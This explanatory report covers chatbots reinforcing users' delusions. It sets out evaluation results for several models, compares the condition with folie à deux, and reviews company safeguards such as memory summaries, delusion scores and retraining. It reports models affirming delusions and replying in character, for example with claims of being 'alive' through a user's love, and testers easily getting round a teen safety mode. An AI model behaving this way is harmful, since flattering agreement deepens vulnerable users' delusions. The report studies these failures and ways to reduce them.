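Size may have mixed effects because a more capable model is also better at continuing a story. In one window, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 mini replied that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense. The full GPT-5.4 called the promise perhaps "the most important thing anyone has said to me". The larger model's reply suits the conversation better, which makes it worse for the user. This explanation is only plausible, since *DelusionEval* did not test why size had these effects.

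A high reasoning setting reduced GPT-5.4's delusional replies by only 2.6 points, which could be chance, even though working through a problem in writing before answering should give a model a chance to notice that a user is deluded. Qwen3.5's reasoning failed in one conversation where a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". The model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was "alive" through the user's love. It then replied in character without checking whether the user also thought the conversation was role-play.

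The large improvement among OpenAI's models came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. By then the company had begun to train its models specifically to handle delusions, and this training may matter more than a model's size or release date. As of early December 2026, these tests appear to have no published results for the leading companies' current models. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

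### The app and the programming interface

Most of these tests reach a model through an API, an interface that lets software send it text directly. Ordinary users reach it through an app, where the company can add its own instructions, filters and stored memories. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and the app for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants at Princeton pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

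GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred the user to help about 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 performed somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore can't adjust API results by a fixed amount to predict what users will see.

In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended help about equally often overall, but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked on the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A test that only counted referrals would miss this difference, which matters because someone who becomes more deluded over an evening would get fewer referrals from GPT-4o as his need for help grew.

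A result can also go out of date within weeks. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint in October, the ratio was roughly reversed. *DelusionEval* reduces this problem by using dated versions of many of the models it tests.

Neither study tested stored memory. The Princeton researchers used temporary chats, and *DelusionEval* sends only the text of the conversation. But memory is central to the lawsuits over Soelberg and Gavalas, whose chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. *DelusionEval* may therefore understate how often some apps give harmful replies.

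### Length, agreement or affection

None of these tests isolates the effect of length. *DelusionEval* added more of the same delusional conversation. Lee's history became longer, stranger and more intimate together. Nicholls and colleagues write that length alone can't explain their results, and they doubt that an equally long but ordinary conversation would do the same harm.

The evidence that the chatbot's earlier agreement matters is somewhat better. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its own replies from the start and went along with delusions less than 5% of the time. In *DelusionEval*, where it usually inherited another chatbot's agreement, it endorsed them in 11.9% of replies. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different users and scoring, and *DelusionEval* picked conversation excerpts full of delusional replies. None of these studies replaced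 the earlier agreement with corrections, which would be a cleaner test.

A model can stop agreeing with a user even after a long history of agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each received 116 turns in which they appeared to have encouraged Lee, and both usually told him that this had been a mistake.

No published test appears to vary only the user's relationship with the chatbot. *DelusionEval* measures relational replies but does not vary them. *Lost in Delusion* includes users who depend emotionally on the chatbot, but their delusions also differ from those of the other users.

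The ratings of the replies to Lee suggest that a warm chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models and one of the riskiest. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the warmest replies in the study when it had Lee's full history, and most of them urged him to get help. But all five models had the same history with Lee, so we can't tell from their scores whether Claude would have been firmer with a stranger.

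## Folie à deux and how far a chatbot resembles the second person

A chatbot that goes along with a user's delusion for weeks behaves a little like a person who comes to share a relative's delusion. French psychiatrists were describing such people by 1860. In 1877 Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret gave the condition its lasting name, folie à deux, or "madness of two".

The comparison matters for treatment. Psychiatrists long taught that the second person in a folie à deux would recover once separated from the first. If this is true, and a chatbot affects people in the same way, taking the chatbot away might be enough.

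### The conditions of 1877

Lasègue and Falret did not think that madness was contagious, except under special circumstances. Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, list the three conditions they set:

- One person is more active and intelligent, and imposes the delusion on a more passive partner.
- The two live closely together, cut off from outside influence.
- The delusion is fairly plausible and draws on common experiences, hopes and fears.

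Psychiatrists now call the first person the primary and the second the secondary. Suppose the man who thinks his uncle is spying on him lives with his sister, and neither of them sees anyone else. He tells her every day that the uncle is watching them. At first she argues, but after some months she starts to notice the uncle's car herself.

In the original account, the sister is not really ill. *Crime and Folie À Deux*, a forensic review, reports that Lasègue and Falret considered the passive partner merely "absurdly credulous". *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* explains that, under the original definition, her ideas would fade quickly once she lived apart from her brother.

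The secondary also helps shape the delusion. *Folie à deux and Homicide for the Holidays*, a 2018 post by the blogger Neurocritic, quotes a translation of the 1877 paper that first described folie à deux. In that account, the secondary resists, gives in little by little, and then influences the primary in turn. Together they "correct, modify, and coordinate" the delusion until both tell it in almost the same words. This resembles the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues propose for chatbots.

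### Gralnick's four subtypes

In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases of folie à deux and sorted them into four types. The medical reference work StatPearls traces each type to a different nineteenth-century description. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed | A person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without it, who drops it after separation | The sister stops suspecting the uncle after a fortnight with a friend |
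| Simultaneous | Two predisposed people who live closely together develop the same delusion at the same time | After a burglary, brother and sister both decide that the uncle arranged it |
| Communicated | The secondary resists for a long time, then keeps the delusion even after separation | The sister gives in after a year and still watches for the uncle's car when she has moved abroad |
| Induced | Someone who already has psychosis takes on new delusions from another person with psychosis | The sister already believes that her neighbours are poisoning her, and now adds the uncle |

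In real pairs, it can be hard to tell whose delusion came first. Bhutani and Huremovic describe a 47-year-old woman who had lived alone with her mother for 27 years. She spent a week in hospital with a stomach illness before anyone thought she needed a psychiatrist. On the day she was due to leave, she asked for the FBI, and her mother told the doctors that the room was "tapped and wired". The doctors could not work out which of them had started it. The daughter had recently told her mother more about an unspecified crime, which suggests that the daughter was the primary. But by the end of the interview, the mother was more frightened and the daughter was calming her down.

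### A diagnosis without a category of its own

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed the condition as shared paranoid disorder in its third edition and shared psychotic disorder in its fourth. The fifth edition, DSM-5, removed it as a separate disorder in 2013 and kept only "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder" as an example within a residual category. The example covers someone whose delusion takes its content from a dominant partner and who may not otherwise fully meet the criteria for delusional disorder.

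The World Health Organization's manual went the same way. ICD-10 had a category for induced delusional disorder, and its successor, ICD-11, has none.

In both DSM-IV and DSM-5, the secondary receives the diagnosis. The primary has schizophrenia, delusional disorder or another illness, and would have that diagnosis even without a partner.

### Does separation cure the secondary?

Collections of published cases provide the best test of the old rule. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) found 64 cases from 1993 to 2005 and kept the 42 that met its criteria. It compared these with 61 cases from 1942 to 1993, which Silveira and Seeman had reviewed.

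| | 1942–1993 | 1993–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 61 | 42 |
| Pair socially isolated | 84% | 64% |
| Relatives or couples | 90% | 98% |
| Secondary had another psychiatric or cognitive disorder | 89% | 29% |
| Psychiatric illness in the secondary's family | 54% | 29% |
| Secondary treated by separation alone | Not recorded | 19% |
| Secondary given medication | Not recorded | At least 62% |

Some of these figures are rough. The 84% reported for isolation doesn't match its count, since 53 of 61 is 87%. The rates of other illness in secondaries, 89% and 29%, differ so much that the two reviews probably counted different things. Even the lower rate doesn't fit well with the classical picture of a healthy but gullible partner, and six of the 42 later secondaries had schizophrenia.

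Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with a deluded person may determine only when the secondary falls ill, because some secondaries would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway. They also argue that primaries and secondaries are similarly vulnerable, since their psychiatric histories did not differ significantly. This second argument is weak because ten primaries and five secondaries had a recorded history, and 42 pairs are too few to distinguish a real difference of that size from chance.

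The treatment figures count against the old rule. Of the 42 secondaries, doctors treated only eight with separation alone. They combined separation with medication for 13, and the review lists 26 under medication alone. These numbers add up to 47, so the categories must overlap, but at least 26 secondaries received medication. If separation reliably cured people, most secondaries should not have needed medication.

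However, doctors may also prescribe a drug without waiting to see whether separation works, and the review records their treatments but not who recovered. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that symptoms can outlast separation. In *Folie à deux* (2005), Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues concluded that most patients need several treatments, including antipsychotics and individual or family therapy. StatPearls warns that separation alone may not be enough, or may even make the condition worse.

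StatPearls also advises doctors to reconsider the diagnosis if the delusion survives separation. Defending the rule with this advice would be circular. A doctor who followed the advice strictly would find that separation cured every case still called folie à deux, because the cases it didn't cure would have been given another diagnosis.

### When a shared delusion turns violent

The old rule does sometimes hold. *Shared Psychotic Disorder and Criminal Responsibility* (Joshi, Frierson and Gunter, 2006) describes three sisters in South Carolina who had withdrawn from everyone else and spent hours praying together. After three days of prayer without sleep, the youngest became convinced that God meant them to have a particular house. They tried to force their way in and attacked the police. Jailers then put all three in one cell, where they fought officers again two days later.

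Hospital staff finally separated them. The youngest, who turned out to have schizophrenia, improved on an antipsychotic, while the delusions of the other two cleared without medication. Sleep may have helped them as much as separation did. A judge found all three not guilty by reason of insanity and forbade them to live together.

Courts rarely reach that result. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (2010), a search of American case law, found only one other case in which a shared delusion supported a verdict of insanity or of "guilty but mentally ill". In that case, an Illinois man relayed messages from God to his wife, who typed them into more than 50 letters, some threatening judges. The review also warns that the diagnosis is "not well validated" and that both lawyers and experts have misused it.

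*Folie à deux and homicide* (Guivarch, Piercecchi-Marti and Poinso, 2018), the main source on killings, reviewed 17 articles. The victim was usually a relative, and the killer sometimes died by suicide afterwards. The risk was greatest when mystical and persecutory delusions were combined. Killings followed events that destabilised the pair. Neurocritic recounts a case from the 1950s in which two teenage girls killed the mother of one of them when a family move threatened to separate the girls.

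Guivarch and colleagues also studied a couple who had wandered through France and Italy for about 20 years on what they believed was a divine mission. The wife was the primary, but the husband, the secondary, killed a child after he felt humiliated by a police check. A chatbot can't commit violence in this way, and in every reported chatbot case the user was the one who acted.

Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother fits this pattern, since his delusions were both mystical and persecutory. The case of the man who wanted revenge for his AI girlfriend also involves the loss of a partner. But these are single cases, and researchers chose the 17 articles because they dealt with violent crime, so this evidence can't show how often shared delusions lead to killing, or whether a deluded person with a partner is more dangerous than one without.

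### Closeness and isolation

Most folie à deux develops slowly between people who share a home. In the later reports that gave a figure, secondaries had lived with the primary's psychosis for about six years on average. Chatbot cases can develop much faster. Jaswant Singh Chail had his Replika companion for three weeks before he went to Windsor, and Ms. A's delusion about her dead brother grew over a few sleepless nights. A user can write to a chatbot all night and fit months of conversation into days.

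The attachment is also one-sided. The man's sister might keep quiet because she has to live with him, or lose patience and leave. A chatbot has no such reasons to agree or leave. Dohnány and colleagues point out that if the man dislikes its character, he can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

Isolation is common in both folie à deux and the chatbot cases, but it can take different forms. Chail had few people around him, but Soelberg lived with his mother, and Jane Doe was urging her former boyfriend to get help. A person who has others around can still talk privately with a chatbot and discount what everyone else says.

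The chatbot has learned from an enormous range of text, so it is not cut off from the world as a secluded sister is. But it cannot see the user's own life, whereas the sister can at least look out of the window to check whether the uncle's car is there. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, illustrates this with a question to Claude about how to recover an inheritance that her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the "difficult family situation" and offered advice about it.

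Lasègue and Falret's third condition, that the delusion be plausible, seems to matter less for chatbots. The sister might believe that an uncle is spying but laugh at the idea that reality is a computer simulation, while several chatbots have gone along with both ideas.

### Who leads

In classical folie à deux, the primary is dominant and seems the cleverer of the two. A chatbot's user leads in one sense, because he chooses the subject and the chatbot builds on what he says. But he may also think the chatbot knows far more than he does. Osler argues that chatbots are unusually seductive because they sound like an objective authority while offering a companion's approval.

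Some evidence suggests that the authority matters more. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw a chatbot as intelligent, and seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor. The task involved general knowledge, so the result may not extend to delusions. It does fit the case of Doe's former boyfriend, who trusted ChatGPT as an expert.

It is also sometimes unclear which person holds which role in human pairs. StatPearls notes that some authors describe partners swapping roles, and the mother and daughter in the medical ward seemed to do so during a single interview.

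### Who has the idea first

In most of the well-described chatbot cases, the initial idea came from the user. Chail had his plan and his beliefs about angels before he opened Replika, Soelberg already found his receipts suspicious, and Ms. A herself raised the idea that her brother had left behind an AI version of himself.

Jonathan Gavalas's case may be an exception if, as his father alleges, Gemini introduced the ideas that it was captive and that agents were in pursuit. Nobody appears to have counted, across a large set of cases, how often the chatbot rather than the user voiced the first delusional idea. Researchers with complete chat logs could do so.

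If the delusion usually starts with the user, the user is the primary and the chatbot resembles a secondary that takes up the delusion and strengthens it. Human secondaries do this too. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* describes a New York custody case in which a mother came to believe that her former husband had abused their children in satanic rituals. The children began to produce "memories" of the abuse and, encouraged by their mother and stepfather, recorded more and more elaborate ones in journals. The mother could then treat the details they added as evidence for her own idea. Soelberg was in much the same position when ChatGPT found references to his mother in a receipt for Chinese food.

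A chatbot is less like a human secondary in how it resists a delusion. The sister in the example argues for months because she knows the uncle and has her own opinion of him. A chatbot may also object at first, as ChatGPT apparently did with Doe's former boyfriend. But many models have no settled view to give up, and some endorse a delusion in their first reply.

### Whether the second party has to believe anything

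The second person in a folie à deux holds the delusion, but it is much less clear that a chatbot believes anything. Dohnány and colleagues avoid the question by using "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play the part of someone who has beliefs. On this reading, the comparison concerns only how each side influences the other's next message.

Psychiatry has one odd precedent for a partner without human beliefs. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* mentions a 1992 report of an elderly woman whose delusions had conditioned her dog's behaviour. If a dog learned to growl at the window whenever its owner was afraid, the growling could easily seem to confirm that somebody was outside, even though the dog knew nothing about an intruder. A chatbot that writes "He is watching you" might confirm a fear in the same way, and far more specifically.

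The official DSM-5 diagnosis is stricter. It applies to the partner of the person who first had the delusion, and only if that partner is delusional too. If the chatbot is the partner and believes nothing, neither party has folie à deux, and the user simply has a delusion that the chatbot has reinforced.

### What separation would mean

The old rule was that the secondary would recover after separation. It did not cover the primary, who was ill to begin with. If a user brought the delusion to the chatbot, he is the primary and the chatbot is the secondary, so even Lasègue and Falret would not have expected taking the chatbot away to cure him.

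The chatbot, by contrast, keeps no trace of the delusion in a new conversation with memory switched off, while the man still believes that the uncle is a spy.

Chail's history fits this, since Sarai disappeared only after he started an antipsychotic, months after his arrest. If a chatbot caused a delusion in someone who had been well, the chatbot would be the primary, and under the old rule the person should recover quickly without it. No published case seems to test this cleanly. Ms. A and the man who had taken psilocybin both received antipsychotics while their delusions were clearing.

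Separating a user from a chatbot would also be harder to enforce. A court can order three sisters to live in different counties, but most people need a phone, and a user can reopen the conversation or find another chatbot within seconds.

### A relationship without a shared belief

In their philosophical account *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) keep the comparison with folie à deux but drop the idea that user and chatbot share a belief. They argue that the two share "relational form", the outward pattern of two people talking to and understanding each other. The user supplies the belief and the emotion, while the chatbot supplies confirmation and keeps the story going.

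Brosnahan and Lipińska start from the grammar of phrases like "I think", which normally indicate that somebody is thinking. They assume that a chatbot has no experiences, so the conversation implies a person who isn't there. They call this conflict ontological dissonance. It can arise without any affection, as in their example of a model that gets a calculation wrong and then explains that it was "lazy and overconfident", as if it had chosen not to try.

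Most people deal with the conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool. But someone lonely or grieving may end up in what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his colleagues called a double bind, a situation in which every response breaks one of two conflicting demands, as when a parent asks a child for a hug while drawing away. For the attached user, leaving the chatbot feels like abandoning someone, but staying requires ignoring what it is. The user can escape by deciding that the chatbot is a person after all and that the company is holding it back.

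From then on, corrections can strengthen the delusion. In an exchange that Brosnahan and Lipińska wrote to illustrate the pattern, the chatbot says that it follows certain guidelines, and the user replies, "That sounds like you're restricted." They also argue that a chatbot's objections carry little weight because it has nothing to lose. A chatbot's refusal feels like company policy, whereas when a sister says that she can't listen to this any more, the relationship is at risk.

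This explains well why Chail stayed attached to his chatbot after it told him it was a robot, but it explains less about Doe's former boyfriend, whose trust in ChatGPT wasn't romantic. Chail's own account of his surrender also counts against the claim about objections, since he credited the chatbot's words about living. The paper presents no new data, and part of its argument relies on a disputed theory about the two halves of the brain. Researchers could test whether disclaimers backfire by giving some attached users a plain explanation of what a chatbot is and others none.

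### A delusion spread across person and chatbot

Osler's account doesn't require a second believer either. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that some thinking takes place partly in the objects and people around us. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in his notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. On this theory, the notebook is part of Otto's memory. The more he uses it, trusts it and fits it to his needs, the more fully it becomes part of his thinking.

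A notebook can hold false information too. Osler imagines Otto relying on a chatbot that adds a non-existent museum to his list of favourites, and perhaps a generated photograph of him there. He would then misremember with the chatbot's help. She extends this to delusions that users bring to the chatbot themselves, with Chail as her main case. His delusional thinking began with him, but she argues that his conversations with Sarai sustained it until it extended across them both.

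Unlike a notebook, a chatbot answers, so Osler gives it a second role as a "quasi-Other", something a person addresses as "you" even while knowing that it isn't human. We depend on other people to tell us what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise, for example, may ask a partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot can seem to give the same kind of confirmation, even though it hasn't heard the noise.

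Psychiatrists have long noted that people seldom act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who believed they were generals never tried to behave like generals. Osler also asks whether Sarai helped Chail act on his private beliefs by making them feel shared. She calls the idea speculative, and it can't fully explain his actions, because he was already acting on his plan before he joined Replika.

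The theory fits the evidence about roles better than folie à deux does, because it works whether the user or the chatbot introduces the first error. But it is hard to test, because almost anything a person relies on, including Chail's journal, can count to some degree as part of their thinking. Another of Osler's examples may be the most useful everyday comparison. A long-married couple who both misremember a holiday can become more certain of the mistake each time they talk about it, even though neither is ill.

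### Where the label misleads

The best argument against calling this folie à deux is that there is only one patient. The word *deux* implies two disordered minds that have drawn each other in and perhaps share the blame. But the chatbot is a product, and the company that sells it can change how it replies to everyone at once, which no doctor can do with two sisters who share a delusion. If a model endorses delusions far more often than competing models do in the same conversations, it has a fault that its makers can correct. Describing the model as a suggestible partner makes that fault seem unavoidable.

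Calling chatbot cases folie à deux also gives them a scientific standing that folie à deux itself doesn't have. After almost 150 years, psychiatrists know the condition mainly from case reports, disagree about how to treat it, and no longer list it as a separate disorder in their main manuals. The resemblance therefore explains rather little about the chatbot cases.

Defenders of the comparison could reply that they mean it as an analogy. Dohnány and colleagues write only that the loop resembles folie à deux in extreme cases, and Brosnahan and Lipińska speak of an analogue. The analogy is a good description of how two parties can elaborate a story together, which the neutral term "AI-associated delusion" leaves out. It is a poor diagnosis or guide to treatment, especially if it leads a family to expect that deleting an app will cure someone.

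### What doctors can still use

In a suspected case of folie à deux, a doctor has to find out about the partner. StatPearls recommends asking a third person about both, and *Folie à Deux and the Courts* recommends that independent examiners see the two separately. A chatbot can't give a useful history, but the chat log may contain everything it and the patient said to each other, a record psychiatrists usually don't have when both partners are human. With the patient's permission, a doctor could read the log to see who introduced each idea and what the chatbot added.

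The older cases also show how easily doctors miss a shared delusion. People with folie à deux often dress, speak and work normally, and the woman in the medical ward alarmed nobody for a week. Doctors may need to ask a few more questions when a polite, competent person mentions ChatGPT in passing.

The literature supports combining treatments. The hospital treating the man who had taken psilocybin kept him away from ChatGPT and also gave him other treatment, which is close to what Suresh Kumar and colleagues recommend for human pairs. Brosnahan and Lipińska add that correcting the patient's beliefs isn't enough, because he may lose his main source of meaning and get nothing in return. They want doctors to help him return to relationships with people who can disagree with him and still care about him.

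The killings that followed a threat to a pair with folie à deux suggest some caution about how to separate a user from a chatbot. These were a handful of extreme cases, and they may not carry over to chatbots at all. Still, before a family takes away the phone of a man who believes his wife lives inside it, somebody should ask him what he thinks will happen to her and what he would do about it.

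## Changing how the chatbot replies

The company behind a chatbot can step in at several points, while a family can only take away the phone. Before the model replies, the company's software chooses which memories to send it and which persona it may play, and can estimate how risky the user's message is. The company can also step in when the model writes its reply and when the session ends.

Almost everyone whose messages go through these steps is in no danger, and a clumsy safeguard can make the chatbot worse for them. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends that researchers count over-refusal as a failure alongside harm. For instance, a chatbot should help a novelist who is writing a paranoid character.

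### Which memories the model receives

The simplest change would be to send the model less of the old conversation, so that it has fewer of its own messages to stay consistent with. Mehta and colleagues found that those messages did the most to keep delusional content going.

But clearing the chat history also removes the warning signs that made some models safer in tests by Nicholls and colleagues. Ideally, the software would keep the evidence that a user is unwell and remove the chatbot's earlier replies that agreed with the user.

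OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, do the first of these. As OpenAI describes them, they add notes about earlier warning signs to the model's input but don't remove the chatbot's old replies. The wording of such notes probably matters a lot. For the man who suspects his uncle, the note "User's uncle monitors him" would present the delusion as fact in the next conversation. A better note would be "User believes his uncle monitors him and has said he must be stopped", which preserves the warning sign.

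OpenAI tested the update on difficult simulated cases. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm, but by only 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. If these are relative gains, 16% could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%.

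The summaries seem to have little downside for ordinary users. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. An inaccurate summary could make the chatbot too cautious with someone who had only been writing a thriller.

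### Which persona it may play

OpenAI's most drastic change of this kind was to withdraw GPT-4o, the model behind most of the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model for good on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, chose GPT-4o on a given day. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

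Some of those people had grown attached to it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported. Companion apps had already faced this problem. When Replika abruptly stopped its companions from doing erotic role-play in February 2023, users described losing a partner, and the company later restored the feature for existing customers.

A sudden change in a chatbot's persona could reinforce a user's delusion as well as feel like a loss. Several people in the chat logs feared that a company would erase a companion they believed was conscious, and one wanted to kill employees because he thought this had happened. If a devoted girlfriend turns into a polite assistant overnight, a user with this fear may take the change as proof that she was erased. A company could reduce this risk by giving notice, explaining the change in its own voice and ending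 the romance gradually. A farewell written in character would be a poor choice because it could read like the last message of someone being silenced. These are inferences from the cases, and no experiment seems to have compared ways of retiring a persona.

OpenAI also responded to the complaints by giving users more control over ChatGPT's tone, including its warmth and enthusiasm, and promising fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". This helps people who found the newer models cold. It could also let an attached user restore some of what the company had removed, although a chatbot can be friendly without agreeing with the user.

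Other companies have concentrated on minors. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes limits meant to stop Google's Gemini from acting as a companion to younger users. Gemini should not claim to be human, simulate intimacy or express needs with them. Character.AI went further and announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Such rules leave adults free to enjoy romantic role-play, but they would not have covered Jonathan Gavalas or Stein-Erik Soelberg, who were both adults.

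An age limit also works only if the safeguards behind it work. *Gemini with Teen Protections*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Gemini's teen version consistently missed serious mental health symptoms and that testers could easily get around its safeguards in conversation.

### Giving the model a running delusion score

Software can also assess each message and pass the result to the model before it replies. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Psychosis* using their DelusionScore, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how closely a text resembles posts from online forums about delusions and related experiences.

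To build it, they took 1,500 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as paranoia and hearing voices, and 1,500 from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. An existing language program turned each post into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each number. To score a new message, it multiplies the message's 384 numbers by their weights, adds the results and a constant to get a total s, and calculates

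score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2.75 gives about 0.94. One message that scored about 0.94 described the world as unreal and full of references to the writer, while a technical message scored about 0.07. The score identified 88% of the posts from delusion-related forums that were held back from training.

The researchers then built simulated users. For each one, they gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, five posts by a real Reddit user and told it to reply in that person's style. Some of these Reddit users had posted at least 100 times in the delusion-related forums. The rest, a comparison group, had never posted about mental health. The researchers matched the two groups on writing style, subject matter and how often they posted. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns.

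In the ordinary version, the chatbot's instructions told it only to respond to the message. In the other version, they also gave the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and told the chatbot to respond "accordingly". The instructions did not explain what a high score meant or how to respond to one. The table shows the average change in the score per turn.

| Chatbot | Delusion-forum users, ordinary chatbot | Delusion-forum users, chatbot given the score | Comparison users, ordinary chatbot |
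|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

All three chatbots responded to a similar degree. The paper's text gives slightly different slopes for the comparison users, but they fall there too. With GPT-5, the delusion-forum users averaged 0.75 over the conversation. A straight line with that average and a slope of +0.021 would start near 0.40 and pass 1, the highest possible score, at about turn 29, so the real rise must slow down. The directions of change were the same in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

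In one example, a simulated user was convinced that a website's moderators were secretly discussing and targeting him. The ordinary chatbot called this alarming and asked whether he had noticed "other patterns that suggest they are watching you", which invites him to find more. The chatbot with the score told him that it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation usually works, help him appeal or find him support.

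It isn't clear that the number itself made the difference. The new instructions also introduced the word "delusion", and Shimgekar and colleagues did not test a random score or a fixed warning such as "This user may be deluded", which might have worked just as well.

The scores also measure only language, so if a chatbot steers the man with the uncle towards a recipe, his score will drop even if he is as convinced as before. A simulated user is likely to follow a change of subject that a frightened person would ignore. Some of the forums concern depersonalisation, in which the world feels unreal but people usually know it is real, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a delusion.

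The score covers only the latest message, so a calm request for directions to the uncle's new house would probably score low. A usable version would have to take earlier high scores into account.

Shimgekar and colleagues gave the score only to chatbots talking with the delusion-forum users, so its effect on other users is unknown. Judging by their accuracy figures, the score wrongly flags between 2% and 6% of ordinary posts. OpenAI estimates that about 100 messages in a million show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the score would catch 88 of the 100 and wrongly flag at least 20,000 others. That might be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot a little more careful, but not if each flag triggers a crisis warning.

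### Having the model check for itself

The model can assess the user before replying, so a separate scoring program isn't strictly necessary. Checking for a delusion and then writing a recommendation worked best of the methods that Aquilina and colleagues compared. Their averages for the four open-weight models show how much this method helped deluded users and what drawbacks it had.

| What the model did before replying | Confirmed the delusion (0–2) | Crisis replies that referred the user to help | Dismissed the user's emotions (0–2) |
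|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.88 | 36% | 0.49 |
| Followed fixed safety instructions | 0.75 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Assessed distress | 0.83 | 38% | 0.46 |
| Checked for a delusion | 0.66 | 39% | 0.66 |
| Checked for a delusion and wrote a recommendation | 0.60 | 45% | 0.65 |
| Summarised the conversation | 0.94 | 28% | 0.48 |

The choice of model mattered far more than any of these methods. Without them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.03 for confirming delusions and referred users to help in 98% of crisis replies. When Aquilina and colleagues re-scored the conversations with a different model as judge, the best method looked stronger, and its effect on referrals for deluded users, which could have been chance in the main analysis, became clear.

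Naming the problem seems important. When models assessed only distress before writing their recommendations, just 3.7% of those for delusional conversations mentioned anything related to delusion. They tended to recommend listening and validating, which is reasonable with a sad user but risky with a deluded one.

In one simulated case, a woman believed that a care home was poisoning her mother and that God wanted her to remove her mother from it. By default, Qwen3-30B called her a "guardian of the unseen" and supported the plan. When it first checked for a delusion, it urged her to talk to a mental health professional before doing anything irreversible. But it also praised her "sacred resolve", and in the published part of the reply it never told her there was no evidence that the staff were poisoning anyone. The reply still got the best possible score for not confirming the delusion, which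 suggests the scoring was fairly lenient.

The drawback was that deluded users got colder replies, with the dismissal score rising by about a third. Human raters often disagreed on that score, so the size of the change is uncertain. Users who were distressed but not deluded got slightly better replies on average, with more referrals and less dismissal.

That average includes some bad replies, because Llama-3.1-8B often labeled ordinary distress as a delusion. In one case, a simulated woman felt that doctors had given up on her sick mother and wanted to try burning sage and lavender oil. The model labeled her as having a messianic delusion, then replied with questions about why she thought the doctors were giving up. Religious people may be especially likely to get such replies.

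### Retraining the model

A company can also train the model to reply differently without any extra step. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on an updated GPT-5, which it had trained with help from more than 170 clinicians to handle delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI used three measures. Below, a "faulty" reply is one that did not fully follow the company's own guidelines.

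| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar problems | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer faulty replies | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard cases | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies | 42% fewer |
| Automated test of hard cases | Earlier GPT-5 | From 27% to 92% compliant | From 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are probably the most informative, because people outside the model's training loop can notice faults that an automated test misses. They are also the least favorable to OpenAI, since a fall of 39% means about six in ten of the undesired replies remained, though OpenAI had chosen these cases for their difficulty. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

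Independent results mostly support an improvement. OpenAI's newer models did far better than GPT-4o both with the simulated user Lee and in *DelusionEval*. But eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 did not at first challenge a character who talked of "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. It suggested emergency services only after he escalated further. This was one role-played conversation, but it involved a threat to someone else, which is the kind of case chatbots have generally handled worst.

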